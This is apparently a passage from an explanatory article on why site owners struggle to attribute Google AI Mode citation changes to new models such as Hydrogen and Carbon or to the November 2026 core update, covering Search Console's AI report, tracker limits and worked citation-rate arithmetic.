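Live retrieval makes it harder to tell which model wrote an answer. Two models may write almost the same answer after reading the same page. Answers may also differ from one day to the next because the same model found different pages, which can look like a change of model. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a substituted model from added retrieval or tools.

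Personalization can also make answers differ. PPC Land reports that AI Mode can draw on a user's Gmail and Google Photos through Personal Intelligence, a feature that reached nearly 200 countries in 2026 and that most users can use without a subscription. Two people could ask Carbon the same question on the same day and get different answers because one of them has a hotel booking in their inbox.

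Test questions like "Name a bird" are so easy that Auto would probably send all 250 to a fast model. The result wouldn't show which model Auto uses for a harder question, such as a ten-year comparison of heating costs. The published collections of model habits are also out of date for AI Mode. Parikh's includes Gemini models up to 3.8 Flash but none from the Gemini 4 family. Because the method always picks the nearest model in its collection, it would attribute Carbon's answers to the wrong model.

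A subscriber can avoid some of these problems by testing inside AI Mode. They could ask the same hard questions with Hydrogen and with Carbon selected, in new conversations on the same day and from the same account, with Personal Intelligence off. A friend who doesn't know which model wrote each answer could then try to sort them. This would show whether the choice of model makes a noticeable difference for the subscriber's questions. It wouldn't prove that the model behind "4 Carbon" is Carbon, but nobody has given a reason to doubt that.

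### Two changes in the same week

Website owners who track how often AI Mode links to them have to work out which model wrote each of thousands of answers. This was especially hard in November because Hydrogen became the default two days into Google's core update, which ran from November 10 to 24.

The core update and Carbon's appearance were even closer together than those dates suggest, because the update took a few days to have a visible effect. Glenn Gabe dated its impact to Friday, November 13, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026) put it around November 14. Carbon appeared for Pro subscribers that weekend.

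Ordinary search results can help separate the effects of the core update from those of the new model, since changing AI Mode's model shouldn't affect ordinary rankings. The search consultant Lily Ray found that sections of six sites, each using one template thousands of times, had fallen quickly in search since the update began. Search Engine Journal reports that she saw similar drops in how often AI Overviews and AI Mode cited them. For those pages, the update is the more likely cause. If a site kept its ordinary rankings but lost links in AI Mode, the new model would be more likely, although AI Mode may also retrieve pages differently from ordinary Search.

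Comparing dates is less helpful. Google advises site owners to compare a full week after a core update with a week before it, which here could mean comparing November 25 to December 1 with November 3 to 9. Hydrogen arrived between those weeks, so the comparison would combine the effects of both changes. The later week also includes Thanksgiving, Black Friday and Cyber Monday.

The core update began two days before Hydrogen arrived, but its effects hadn't appeared by then, so data from those two days can't isolate the ranking change. A logging fault also lowered the number of AI impressions Google recorded from November 9 to 11. Outside tracking tools were little help, since Gabe found them "all over the place" until about November 20.

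The next comparison may be no easier, because Neon reached AI Mode on December 3 and Google has announced another core update for the same month. According to Search Engine Journal's *Core Updates, Ranking Feedback, Google-Agent & WordPress* (2026), the update will affect how Google ranks pages for longer and more complex questions, which are common in AI Mode.

### What Search Console reports

Search Console, Google's reporting tool for website owners, has a separate report for AI features, but the report doesn't break down its data by model. Google opened it to all sites on August 31. At first it showed only impressions, the number of times people saw links to a site in an AI feature. Around the start of December, Google added clicks and the click-through rate, which is clicks divided by impressions.

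Site owners can filter these numbers by page, country, device and date, and separate text searches from those that include images or other media. They can't separate AI Mode from AI Overviews, according to International Business Times' *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). A rise in impressions on November 12 could therefore come from Hydrogen in AI Mode, Hydrogen in AI Overviews, or more people seeing AI Overviews.

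Google is also introducing impression share, a measure closer to what site owners want to know. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* defines it as the percentage of AI responses to a group of similar searches that include at least one link to the site. But International Business Times reports that Google shows it only in five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. A rise from 24% to 36% would not show, because both figures fall in the same range.

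### When the mix of models changes

A site's citation rate can change just because a different model writes some of the answers, even if the site, the rankings and the models themselves stay the same. Suppose Hydrogen cites a gardening site in 20% of its answers about lawns, and Carbon cites it in 30%. If Hydrogen writes every answer at first and a fifth of them then move to Carbon, the site's overall rate rises from 20% to 22% (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 30%). The site's owner might wrongly attribute the increase to a new article.

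| Share of answers from Carbon | Rate across all users | Rate a tracker without a subscription records |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 1% | 20.1% | 20% |
| 20% | 22% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 20% |

Trackers typically send AI Mode a fixed list of questions and record the links in the answers. To get answers from Carbon, a tracker must be signed in to a personal account with a paid plan and select Carbon from the menu. Otherwise, it gets answers from the free default model. Search Console presumably counts Carbon's answers together with those from other models, so its data could differ from a tracker's even if both are accurate.

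The real effect is probably closer to the second row than the third, because most AI Mode users don't pay and many subscribers will leave the default on. The effect could be larger for a site about programming or AI, whose readers are more likely to subscribe and choose a model.

By the usual statistical formula, a tracker would need about 6,500 answers before the change and 6,500 after it to have an 80% chance of telling a 20% citation rate from a 22% one. Comparing the models directly is much easier, since about 290 answers from each would be enough to tell 20% from 30%. That test might take several days because of Carbon's daily limit, and the tracker would have to ask both models the same questions. Otherwise, if people save Carbon for hard questions and the site is good on those, Carbon could seem to favor the site even if Hydrogen would have cited it just as often.

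Even with both rates, a tracker couldn't calculate the site's overall rate without the share of answers each model writes, which Google doesn't seem to have published. That share could instead be calculated from the two rates and the overall rate. For example, an overall rate of 22% would imply that Carbon wrote a fifth of the answers. But this requires an exact overall rate for AI Mode alone, and Search Console provides only a range that also includes AI Overviews.
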